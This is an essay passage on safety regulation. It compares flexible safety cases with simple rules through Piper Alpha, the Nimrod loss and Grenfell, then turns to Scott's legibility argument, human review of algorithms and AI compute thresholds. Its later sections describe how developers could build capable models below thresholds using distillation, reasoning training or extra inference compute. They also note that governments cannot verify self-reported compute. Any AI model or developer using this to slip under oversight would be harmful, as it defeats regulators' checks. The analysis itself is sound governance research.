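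The evidence that Britain's 1992 offshore safety regulations work is weaker than their reputation suggests. Since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, no fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people. But such disasters were already rare. If the old regime would have produced one every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 34 years since 1992 would still be about one in four. Serious leaks of oil and gas, which happen often enough to show a trend, have become less common since the mid-1990s.

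Several other things changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to their pipelines, a simple equipment rule aimed at what had fed the fire. It also moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. When the Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them, even though it had accepted their safety cases.

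### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in the fuselage. The aircraft's safety case was only 18 months old.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He reports that the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. A competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft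 with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as a form to complete. BAE Systems, the contractor, left more than 40 per cent of the hazards it had listed unresolved, and the ministry's team accepted the result.

Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were warnings, but they alarmed nobody, as Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2013 speech to the oil industry, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published. The air force later flew the ageing Nimrods harder, while the ministry cut budgets, reorganised itself and outsourced the safety case.

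Any official can check that a safety case exists, but only an expert with plenty of time can tell whether it is sound. A busy organisation will be tempted to check that it exists and assume that it is sound. The flexible regime then becomes a simple rule, "have a safety case", which has very little to do with whether the aircraft might catch fire. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that the Nimrod safety case also did harm, because it gave people a false sense of security and diverted effort from managing real hazards. It also quotes Cullen's comment in a later rail inquiry that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

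Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them simpler. The Nimrod Review proposed that they be called "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety, and that they be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the equipment. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had also advised the military to discourage its constant use of PowerPoint. Shorter documents are easier to criticise, but a reader must still be willing to criticise them.

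### Grenfell Tower

Since the mid-1980s, English building law had mostly set goals and let builders choose how to meet them. Outer walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and official guidance described ways to achieve this. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had added aluminium panels to the outside that were filled with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

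The government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, to review the system. Her final report, in May 2018, kept the law's emphasis on outcomes but proposed making named people responsible for safety at each stage of a tall residential building's life. A regulator would have to approve the design before construction and the finished building before anyone moved in, and the owner would then maintain a safety case. Hackitt did not recommend banning combustible cladding. She thought the industry's incompetence and indifference went far beyond the choice of panels, and warned that relying on a ban could create a false sense of security.

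On the day her report appeared, the housing secretary, James Brokenshire, promised to consult on a ban.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | The fire kills 72 people. |
| May 2018 | Hackitt recommends the new system, and Brokenshire promises to consult on a ban. |
| December 2018 | The ban takes effect for new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing with a floor at least 18 metres up. |
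| April 2022 | Parliament passes the Building Safety Act, which creates most of Hackitt's system. |
| December 2022 | Ministers extend the ban to hotels and hostels, and ban Grenfell's type of panel on buildings of any height. |
| October 2023 | The new regulator begins to approve designs before construction. |
| September 2024 | The public inquiry publishes its final report. |

The ban took effect seven months after Hackitt reported, while the main part of her system took more than five years. Ministers said that a ban would be clearer than the existing rules, which much of the industry had misread or ignored, and that people had a right to feel safe in their homes. The case is close to a direct test of the claim that simple rules win, because one government considered both proposals after the same disaster. It adopted the simple rule first, but it adopted the flexible system as well.

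Politicians may have preferred a ban because it was visible. Survivors, members of Parliament and the architects' professional body had attacked Hackitt's report for leaving one out, and a ban gave Brokenshire a simple answer to them, as Weaver's theory of blame avoidance would predict. Brokenshire also said that the panels on Grenfell had already been unlawful, so the ban partly repeated existing law. It applied only to new building work and did nothing for people already living behind similar panels, who needed money and builders to replace them. The original version left out hotels, although guests asleep on the twentieth floor face much the same danger as residents.

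The ban can also be read as a sound response to a flexible regime that had failed. In its final report, the inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by government and the construction industry, and found faults in nearly every part of the system that required judgement. The official guidance was unclear and out of date, yet designers and inspectors treated following it as proof that they had met the law. Manufacturers manipulated fire tests and misled their customers. Private inspectors and local councils competed for builders' business, which gave both a reason to be lenient. The government saw this type of panel burn violently in a 2001 test but neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. If nobody in the system can be relied on to judge whether a wall is safe, it makes sense to base the rule on something that takes less judgement to check, such as the panel's fire class. Hackitt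 accepted in her own report that materials which hardly burn were the lower-risk choice.

The old regime also relied on a simple test. For the outer surface of tall buildings, the guidance accepted a rating called Class 0, a proxy based on how flames spread across a material's surface and how much heat it gave off. A panel with a thin aluminium face could get the rating despite its plastic filling. Part of what failed at Grenfell was therefore a checkable measure that matched the real fire risk poorly. The 2018 ban replaced it with a better simple rule, a stricter European classification that takes account of the whole panel.

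The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, licences for the main contractors on high-risk buildings, recognised qualifications for fire engineers, and a warning in the guidance that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law. These measures would all make the people who exercise judgement more competent or more independent, and the inquiry did not ask the government to replace their judgement with prohibitions.

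In 1999 a fire spread up the outside of a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, and killed one man. A parliamentary committee then recommended that all cladding be either non-combustible or proven safe in a full-scale test, saying that the country should not have to wait for a fire that killed many people. The government left Class 0 in the guidance. It thus passed over a fairly simple rule with good evidence behind it in 2000, yet a similar rule was adopted in 2018, after 72 people had died and voters were looking for someone to blame. The later rule was hardly any simpler. Politics therefore seems to explain the timing of the ban better than the evidence does, though the evidence gives good reasons for its content. Ministers also kept Hackitt's system once the ban was in place, which suggests that they cared about more than being seen to act.

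It is less clear how well each has protected people. The ban must have made a repeat of Grenfell less likely in new towers, because it removes most of the fuel from their walls. It does not cover faulty fire doors, missing barriers inside walls or bad evacuation plans, which Hackitt's system is supposed to catch. The ban also excludes buildings below 18 metres, such as a student block in Bolton, just under that height, where fire spread over the cladding in November 2019, though everyone got out. Under Hackitt's system, many developers were by 2025 waiting far longer than the 12 weeks the new regulator was meant to take to decide on their designs. In mid-2025, eight years after Grenfell, builders had finished work on only about a third of the roughly 5,000 existing residential buildings in England that the government knew to have unsafe cladding.

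## Field studies of legibility: what is lost when a safeguard must be visible

In the Nimrod and Grenfell cases, officials could see a document or a fire rating, but not how the aircraft or the wall would behave in a fire. The political scientist James C. Scott studied similar gaps in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), using the histories of forests, farms and cities. Few of his cases involve safety law, but his argument applies to any safeguard that an outsider must be able to check.

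### Scott's argument

Scott argues that a government can't tax or protect what it can't count, so it records a few features of a thing and ignores the rest. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters wanted to know how much timber a forest held. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through sample plots with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail into every tree and worked out the count from the nails left over. The count left out the acorns, fodder and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same forest.

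The record also leaves out practical knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to write down. A work-to-rule strike shows how much of this knowledge an ordinary job requires. Scott mentions Paris taxi drivers who jammed the city's traffic by obeying every article of the traffic code, which means the code did not contain everything drivers needed to know.

An incomplete record does little harm unless somebody has the power to remake the world to match it and the missing parts matter. Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it could more easily provide schools and collect taxes. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, reports that many farmers ended up on poor or unfamiliar soil, too far from their fields to guard the crops, and that crowding encouraged cholera and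 livestock disease. Farmers softened the policy's effects by running away, smuggling and stalling.

Scott thought the worst disasters needed four conditions together: a society the state could easily read, planners with too much faith in planning, an authoritarian government, and a population too weak to resist. Safety regulators in democracies deal with courts, newspapers and lobbyists, so Scott's theory predicts smaller failures from rules such as speed limits than from Tanzania's planned villages.

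### What the German forests yielded

The foresters then made the forest resemble their records. They cleared the undergrowth and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine in even-aged stands that were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well. The decline took about a century to appear, because the trees were living partly on soil the old mixed forest had built up. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

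This loss doesn't prove that the old forest was better, even as a source of timber. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hectare of mixed forest yields 300 cubic metres of saleable wood per generation and the first spruce planting yields 500. A fall of 20 to 30 per cent leaves 350 to 400, still more than before. The owner has also had a lifetime's use of the extra 200 cubic metres from the first harvest.

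The comparison looks worse for spruce once it includes what the villagers lost and what repairs cost. Later foresters put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace the birds and insects that had lived in the undergrowth. Average yields also don't reflect the risk of losing a whole forest at once. Trees of the same age and species are vulnerable to the same storms and pests, so a single storm or infestation can destroy an entire stand.

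That risk is still visible in German forests. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that the country's spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022, to just over a billion cubic metres. Bark beetles are a large part of the danger. *Endangered spruce stands and spruce bark beetle* (2023), by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reports that they can destroy entire stands during and after hot, dry years, and that heavy infestations kill even healthy trees.

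Stocks of pine, the other favourite of the early foresters, rose by 24 million cubic metres over the same decade, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. Many of today's spruce forests are also newer than the ones Scott described. Foresters planted them after the Second World War, according to the German broadcaster DW, when the Allies took timber as reparations and, by some estimates, as much as a tenth of the country's forest was cut down. German foresters had been warning against pure stands since the nineteenth century, but the country planted spruce anyway because it grows fast and straight. This suggests that people may choose a simple system even when they know what it leaves out.

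### Why steady control can make a system fragile

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) similarly argue that a natural system becomes less resilient when managers try to hold it steady by reducing its natural range of variation. Their "Golden Rule" is to keep the kinds and ranges of variation that the system depends on.

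Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) explains the mechanism using African grassland, where some grasses have deep roots and survive drought, while others grow faster and taste better to animals but die in drought. Wild herds used to graze an area intensely and then move on. They ate most of the tasty grasses, which let the deep-rooted ones spread. Ranchers instead kept a moderate number of cattle on the land all year. The fast-growing grasses then outcompeted the deep-rooted ones every season, and for a while the land produced more. But as the deep-rooted grasses declined, the next severe drought could turn the pasture into shrubland, perhaps permanently.

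Holling found the same sequence in the forests of eastern Canada. Spraying against an insect called the spruce budworm kept trees alive in the 1950s and 1960s, and paper mills expanded. The spraying also left large areas of similar foliage, which exposed the forest and the mills to a worse outbreak than any before.

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used mathematical models of a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland, and concluded that continually smoothing out changes over two to four years can cause harmful changes in the long run. Models can show that this is possible, but not how often real managers cause it.

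Holling also looked for counterexamples and found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals have been extremely successful even though they hold their body temperature almost constant, close to the level that would kill them. But they can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. Holling concludes that tight control always reduces resilience in the part under control, though the animal as a whole can thrive.

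The analogy with safety law is loose, because a tower block doesn't benefit from an occasional fire. It fits better where people learn from small failures. A regulator who rewards companies for reporting no incidents will probably receive fewer reports, and may learn about a weakness only when it causes a disaster.

### Preparing for an accident nobody has predicted

Wildavsky developed this idea for public policy in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts resilience with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent particular dangers. Anticipation works well if experts know what will go wrong and what to do about it. If they don't, they may spend money on the wrong danger and have little left when another one arrives.

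Suppose that one of ten equally likely accidents will happen and cause £100 million of damage. A government can afford either to prevent one of the ten or to run an emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. Prevention saves £10 million on average, and the emergency service saves £50 million. If experts learn that one accident has more than a 50 per cent chance of happening, preventing it is better. Prevention is also better if the accidents are so destructive that an emergency service could not reduce the damage, which fits Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm.

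Resilience is also hard to see. A minister can point to a sea wall and say which flood it will stop, but empty hospital beds look like waste until an emergency fills them. This probably makes general preparedness easy to cut from a budget, even though, if Wildavsky is right, it is most valuable when people know least about the dangers they face.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how communities manage shared resources, warned in 2007 against applying a single remedy everywhere. In ASU News' *Articles detail why conservation efforts often fail*, she compares this practice to doctors once prescribing two aspirin for every illness. She wanted policymakers to diagnose each case first, for example by asking how big a fishery or forest is and who uses it.

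Ostrom's warning is compatible with simple rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described Spanish farmers who took water from a canal in turn. The next farmer waiting for water would notice if the previous one took too long, so the rule took almost no effort to check. Lobster fishers in Maine cut a V-shaped notch in the tail of egg-bearing females, and nobody may sell a notched lobster. These rules are as simple as any a distant ministry could write, but they also draw on local knowledge.

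*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox 2016) combines the arguments of Scott, Holling and Meffe, and the anthropologist James Acheson into one theory. It uses "command and control" to mean an excess of central authority, not regulation as such. Communities that manage their own resources often regulate equipment too. In Cox's account, a central remedy can do damage by adding something that doesn't suit local conditions or by suppressing something that was working. Officials then often respond to the symptoms with more remedies of the same kind, as the foresters did with their nesting boxes.

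### What visible rules protect

*Seeing Like a State* itself contains good evidence that visible standards can protect people. Before the metric system, French measures varied from one district to the next, and lords could exploit this. A lord might collect grain rent in a bigger basket than the one he used to lend grain, or insist on a heaped basket instead of a level one. A peasant who complained had to argue about local custom with the person who controlled it. In 1789, many French communities asked for uniform measures in the lists of grievances they sent to the king. A standard litre helped tax collectors, but it also let a peasant prove that a lord was cheating.

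A fixed safety limit lets neighbours, journalists and courts catch an official who is lenient with a polluter. If the limit depends on an inspector's experience, they have to take the inspector's word for it. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott acknowledged that the state's simplifications are essential to modern welfare and freedom. He objected mainly to people who impose them and won't listen to local people.

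Scott's choice of cases is another weakness, because they can show how simplification does harm but not how likely it is to do so. Suppose governments simplify something in 1,000 projects and 20 end in disaster. A historian who studies only those 20 will find simplification every time, but would also have found it in the other 980. DeLong asks why the book opens with a failure in Germany when English farmers had used systematic experiments to find crop rotations that kept their land productive. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s was centrally planned and relied on counting cases, though its workers also depended on villagers to tell them who was ill.

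DeLong also complains that Scott barely acknowledges Friedrich Hayek, who had argued decades earlier that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among the people they plan for. Hayek's argument is harder to apply to safety regulation, because a factory manager who knows better than any official how to run the plant has a reason to use that knowledge to make money, but may have much less reason to use it to protect the neighbours.

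Legibility also depends on who is looking, as Scott's example of the Durham Road shows. In *Legibility as a relationship*, MacIver adds that no village's weights were harder to understand than another's, but a government had to deal with hundreds of sets. It was also more powerful than any merchant, so the merchants did the converting. The balance of power might be reversed between a small regulator and a large AI company. If the company decides how to present its evidence, officials may have to learn its categories and will struggle to notice what those categories omit.

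### A human signature on a machine's decision

Many governments now use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan guarantee or bail, and a common safeguard is to require a person to approve the result. An inspector can easily check that a name is on the file, but it is much harder to find out whether that person improves the decision.

Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors, which corrects 15 cases, but also overrules the algorithm in 2 per cent of the 950 cases it got right, which spoils 19. The total rises from 50 errors to 54, and all 1,000 files carry a signature. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

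**c × e > f × (1 − e)**

Here e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly changes. For the reviewer to reduce the total number of errors, c must be more than 19 times f when the error rate is 5 per cent, and more than 99 times f when it is 1 per cent. It therefore gets harder for a reviewer to help as the algorithm improves. The formula counts all errors equally, but a reviewer who spoils a few minor decisions could still be worth having if they prevent a disastrous one.

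Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or require that the human role be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice, and explanations of its reasoning don't reliably help. Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because an agency can cite human oversight to defend a doubtful algorithm and blame the human supervisor when something goes wrong.

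Later research mostly supports this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

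Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

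Removing human reviewers can be worse still. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which gave wrong answers for people with irregular work. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. After the government cut most of these checks, it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. The staff could get information the algorithm lacked, such as payslips from an employer. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's score has much less to add.

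Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human review they propose. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would be a better safeguard than a signature, but someone would have to judge the evidence, and an agency could turn that into paperwork too.

### Problems that leaders can understand

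Visibility could also affect which safety problems researchers solve. In the online essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while they can see an unsolved problem with it. If they don't understand a problem, they may allow it anyway. Solving a problem they do understand therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for work on the problems they don't.

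Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it solves the last problem its leaders understand, which will happen in 2030. Researchers need until 2031 to solve another problem that the leaders don't understand, so the world is exposed to that second problem for a year. If extra work solves the first problem in 2028, the company releases the system then, and the exposure lasts three years. If someone instead persuades the leaders that the second problem is real, they wait until 2031 and there is no exposure. Wei Dai concludes that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

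The most common objection in the many replies to the essay was that leaders don't wait. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even with clear evidence of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Wei Dai answered that the argument still works if it covers only problems that do delay a release, such as a model's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons. But the argument then applies to far less research. One commenter's example of what it would exclude was work on the document that sets out how a model should behave, because a poor document would make the model more dangerous but probably wouldn't delay its release by a day.

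Others questioned whether researchers can neatly separate visible problems from hidden ones. Wei Dai attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the counterargument that work on today's models may teach researchers what they need for harder problems later. Dangers may also become easier to see and study as models get closer to causing them. One commenter argued instead that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. The commenter's example was training models on human ratings of their answers, which can make their behaviour look better to the raters without necessarily making it safe.

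Several readers asked for examples of illegible problems. Wei Dai at first declined, saying that readers would dismiss any real example, but later published a list. One reader suspected that many neglected problems deserve to be neglected. This suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a danger that only a few experts can see from one that those experts have imagined. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to do so, and neither the essay nor the replies measured how often an understood problem has delayed a release.

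Wei Dai agreed with a commenter that leaders most need to realise they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see. This is an argument for the training limit, a crude rule that uses computation as a visible stand-in for danger. It stops a large model even if nobody can name the problem, whereas the risk duty can stop a model only if somebody can explain to a regulator what is wrong with it. But the developer will eventually ask for a licence, and officials will again be able to consider only the dangers they understand.

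## Compute thresholds: a simple AI rule in operation

Several governments have written thresholds for training computation into law. Developers whose models exceed a threshold must report to officials, test their models or publish safety plans, but none of these laws bans a model for being large.

### Counting the operations

A language model is mostly a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text that engineers have cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, the computer makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a rough formula:

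**C = 6 × N × D**

The number of operations needed to train a model, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but well below California's 10²⁶. An inspector can check this estimate against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

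Some capable models fall below both lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 started from a model with 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion of which help to process any one token. Training that model on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and later training added more. An official who misapplied the formula by counting all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the European line.

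Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that there was no standard way to measure training computation. They thought the details hardly mattered, because the computation used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent disagreement amounts to about seven weeks of growth, though it still matters to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

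### What crossing the line triggers

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
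| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; larger firms also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | Signed in March 2026 |

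President Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, twice the computation used to train the largest model of 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the threshold had applied to many models. Even in April 2025, only two publicly available models exceeded it, according to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

A model above the European compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or influential. A simple rule therefore settles most cases, and a standard is available for the rest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now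 inspect AI models*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The cost test in SB 1047 would have made coverage under California's first threshold depend on the price of computing. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1, the same run would cost $69 million and the bill would not have covered the model, although it would be just as dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all.

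A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the computation threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test and dropped many of the duties. The revenue threshold was first set at $100 million and later raised to $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the amendment that introduced the $100 million figure as a way to avoid overburdening small startups. New York copied both the computation and revenue thresholds, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Illinois has since passed its own frontier-model law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

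California's fines are small next to the cost of the models. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the $139 million run. A developer also has to pay people to write reports and run tests, but it would make little sense to build a worse model just to avoid these duties. The European fines give developers a stronger reason to care about the threshold.

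### The case for counting

Heim and Koessler think computation is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so the law can impose duties before a dangerous model exists. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model, and greater capability usually means greater potential for harm.

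The link between computation and capability makes evasion less rewarding. A developer that stays under a computation limit by training less will usually end up with a weaker model, which is part of the law's purpose. French peasants who bricked up their windows, by contrast, paid less tax and kept the same house. The argument depends on computation remaining the main route to capability.

Computation also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. The 2024 Transformer essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics overlook this. If the law judged every model by its abilities instead, every developer would have to pay for tests. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them above the threshold, and a full set of safety tests costs $500,000 per model. Testing only those ten would cost $5 million, while testing all 1,000 would cost $500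 million, most of it spent on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Transformer also doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size, with a good chance of being caught. But that chance depends on someone checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. In practice, computation has been easy to declare, but its checkability is mostly hypothetical. The limits on oil discharges at sea were also precise, and captains broke them when nobody was watching.

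### What the count leaves out

A 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and policy researchers from Google DeepMind described three ways in which computation was becoming a worse proxy. When the European Union drafted its law, pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training computation. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

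Some operations now add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 probably started from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and received extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. Yet scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of computation for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

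This undermines Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that regulators count only pre-training. They reasoned that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent. A year later, Epoch AI reported that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training began at a tenth of pre-training and kept up that pace, it would catch up with pre-training in about half a year. The European and Californian laws include later training in their totals, which now looks wise. But they give every operation the same weight, so a model could stay below the threshold and outperform larger ones.

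Developers also use computation that the usual count misses. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation. If officials count only the student's training, a developer could keep the teacher in-house and release a student that falls far below the threshold. Developers may also use other models to write or select training text, or to grade a model's answers during training. The European law counts the computation used to write artificial training text, but Biden's order did not.

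Finally, what a model can do depends on how people use it. Tools such as a web browser or a programming environment can make it much more capable without further training, and so can extra computation while it works on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none creates a duty based on computation used after training. It also lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: adapt a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing model, or use more computation when the model runs.

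Heim and Koessler knew that better methods would gradually weaken the link between computation and danger, and expected regulators to adjust the threshold. Epoch AI replies that adjusting the threshold would work if pre-training were simply becoming more efficient. But when developers change the whole training process, it argues, regulators may also have to change what they count, and nobody yet understands how the different kinds of training combine. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most computation, and thinks thresholds can still help in choosing which models to examine.

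The threshold is therefore more likely to cover the first model with a dangerous ability than later ones. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, and recent progress seems faster. At the threefold rate, an ability that first appears at 10²⁷ operations would take 10²⁶ about two years later and 10²⁵ about four years later. Regulators could first study the danger in a few large models, but they would need another safeguard by the time smaller developers could reproduce the ability.

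### How many models cross, and who stays below

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models the existing thresholds would cover. They expected the world's total AI computation to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
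|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast may overstate how many models a particular government has to deal with, because it includes models that developers never offer there, or understate it, because it leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may have duties of their own. Public figures are too rough to show whether 2026 ended near the forecast. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. In October, Rijo was still using an Epoch AI count from June 2025, which found 33 models from 12 developers. Both reports are consistent with rapid growth.

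If the forecast is roughly right, the European threshold will soon do little to narrow the set of models regulators must watch. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 165 models to watch, the unit would have more than four per staff member.

A threshold could instead move with the industry. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and estimated that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That steady number would suit a small agency. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule covered its model, because that would depend on what its rivals had trained. If one company trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ would fall outside the rule without being any safer.

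Nobody seems to have found AI models bunched just below a legal line, as French firms are at 49 employees. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both below 10²⁵ operations, but that doesn't show that their developers were avoiding the European law. Other factors could explain it, such as expensive chips, American export controls that restrict China's supply, and the lower cost of running smaller models. Bunching would also be hard to detect, because outsiders usually have to estimate a model's computation. If estimates can be off by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would hide any cluster. Even regulators who receive exact figures from developers above the line won't see the figures for models just below it.

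### Other things a law could count

In their California expert report, Bommasani and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger and generally advised against those based only on a developer's size. They considered computation the most attractive measure of cost, though best combined with other measures. They found triggers based on tested risks or a model's actual effects promising but still hard to use.

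| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | A small model with better training, tools or more time to think |
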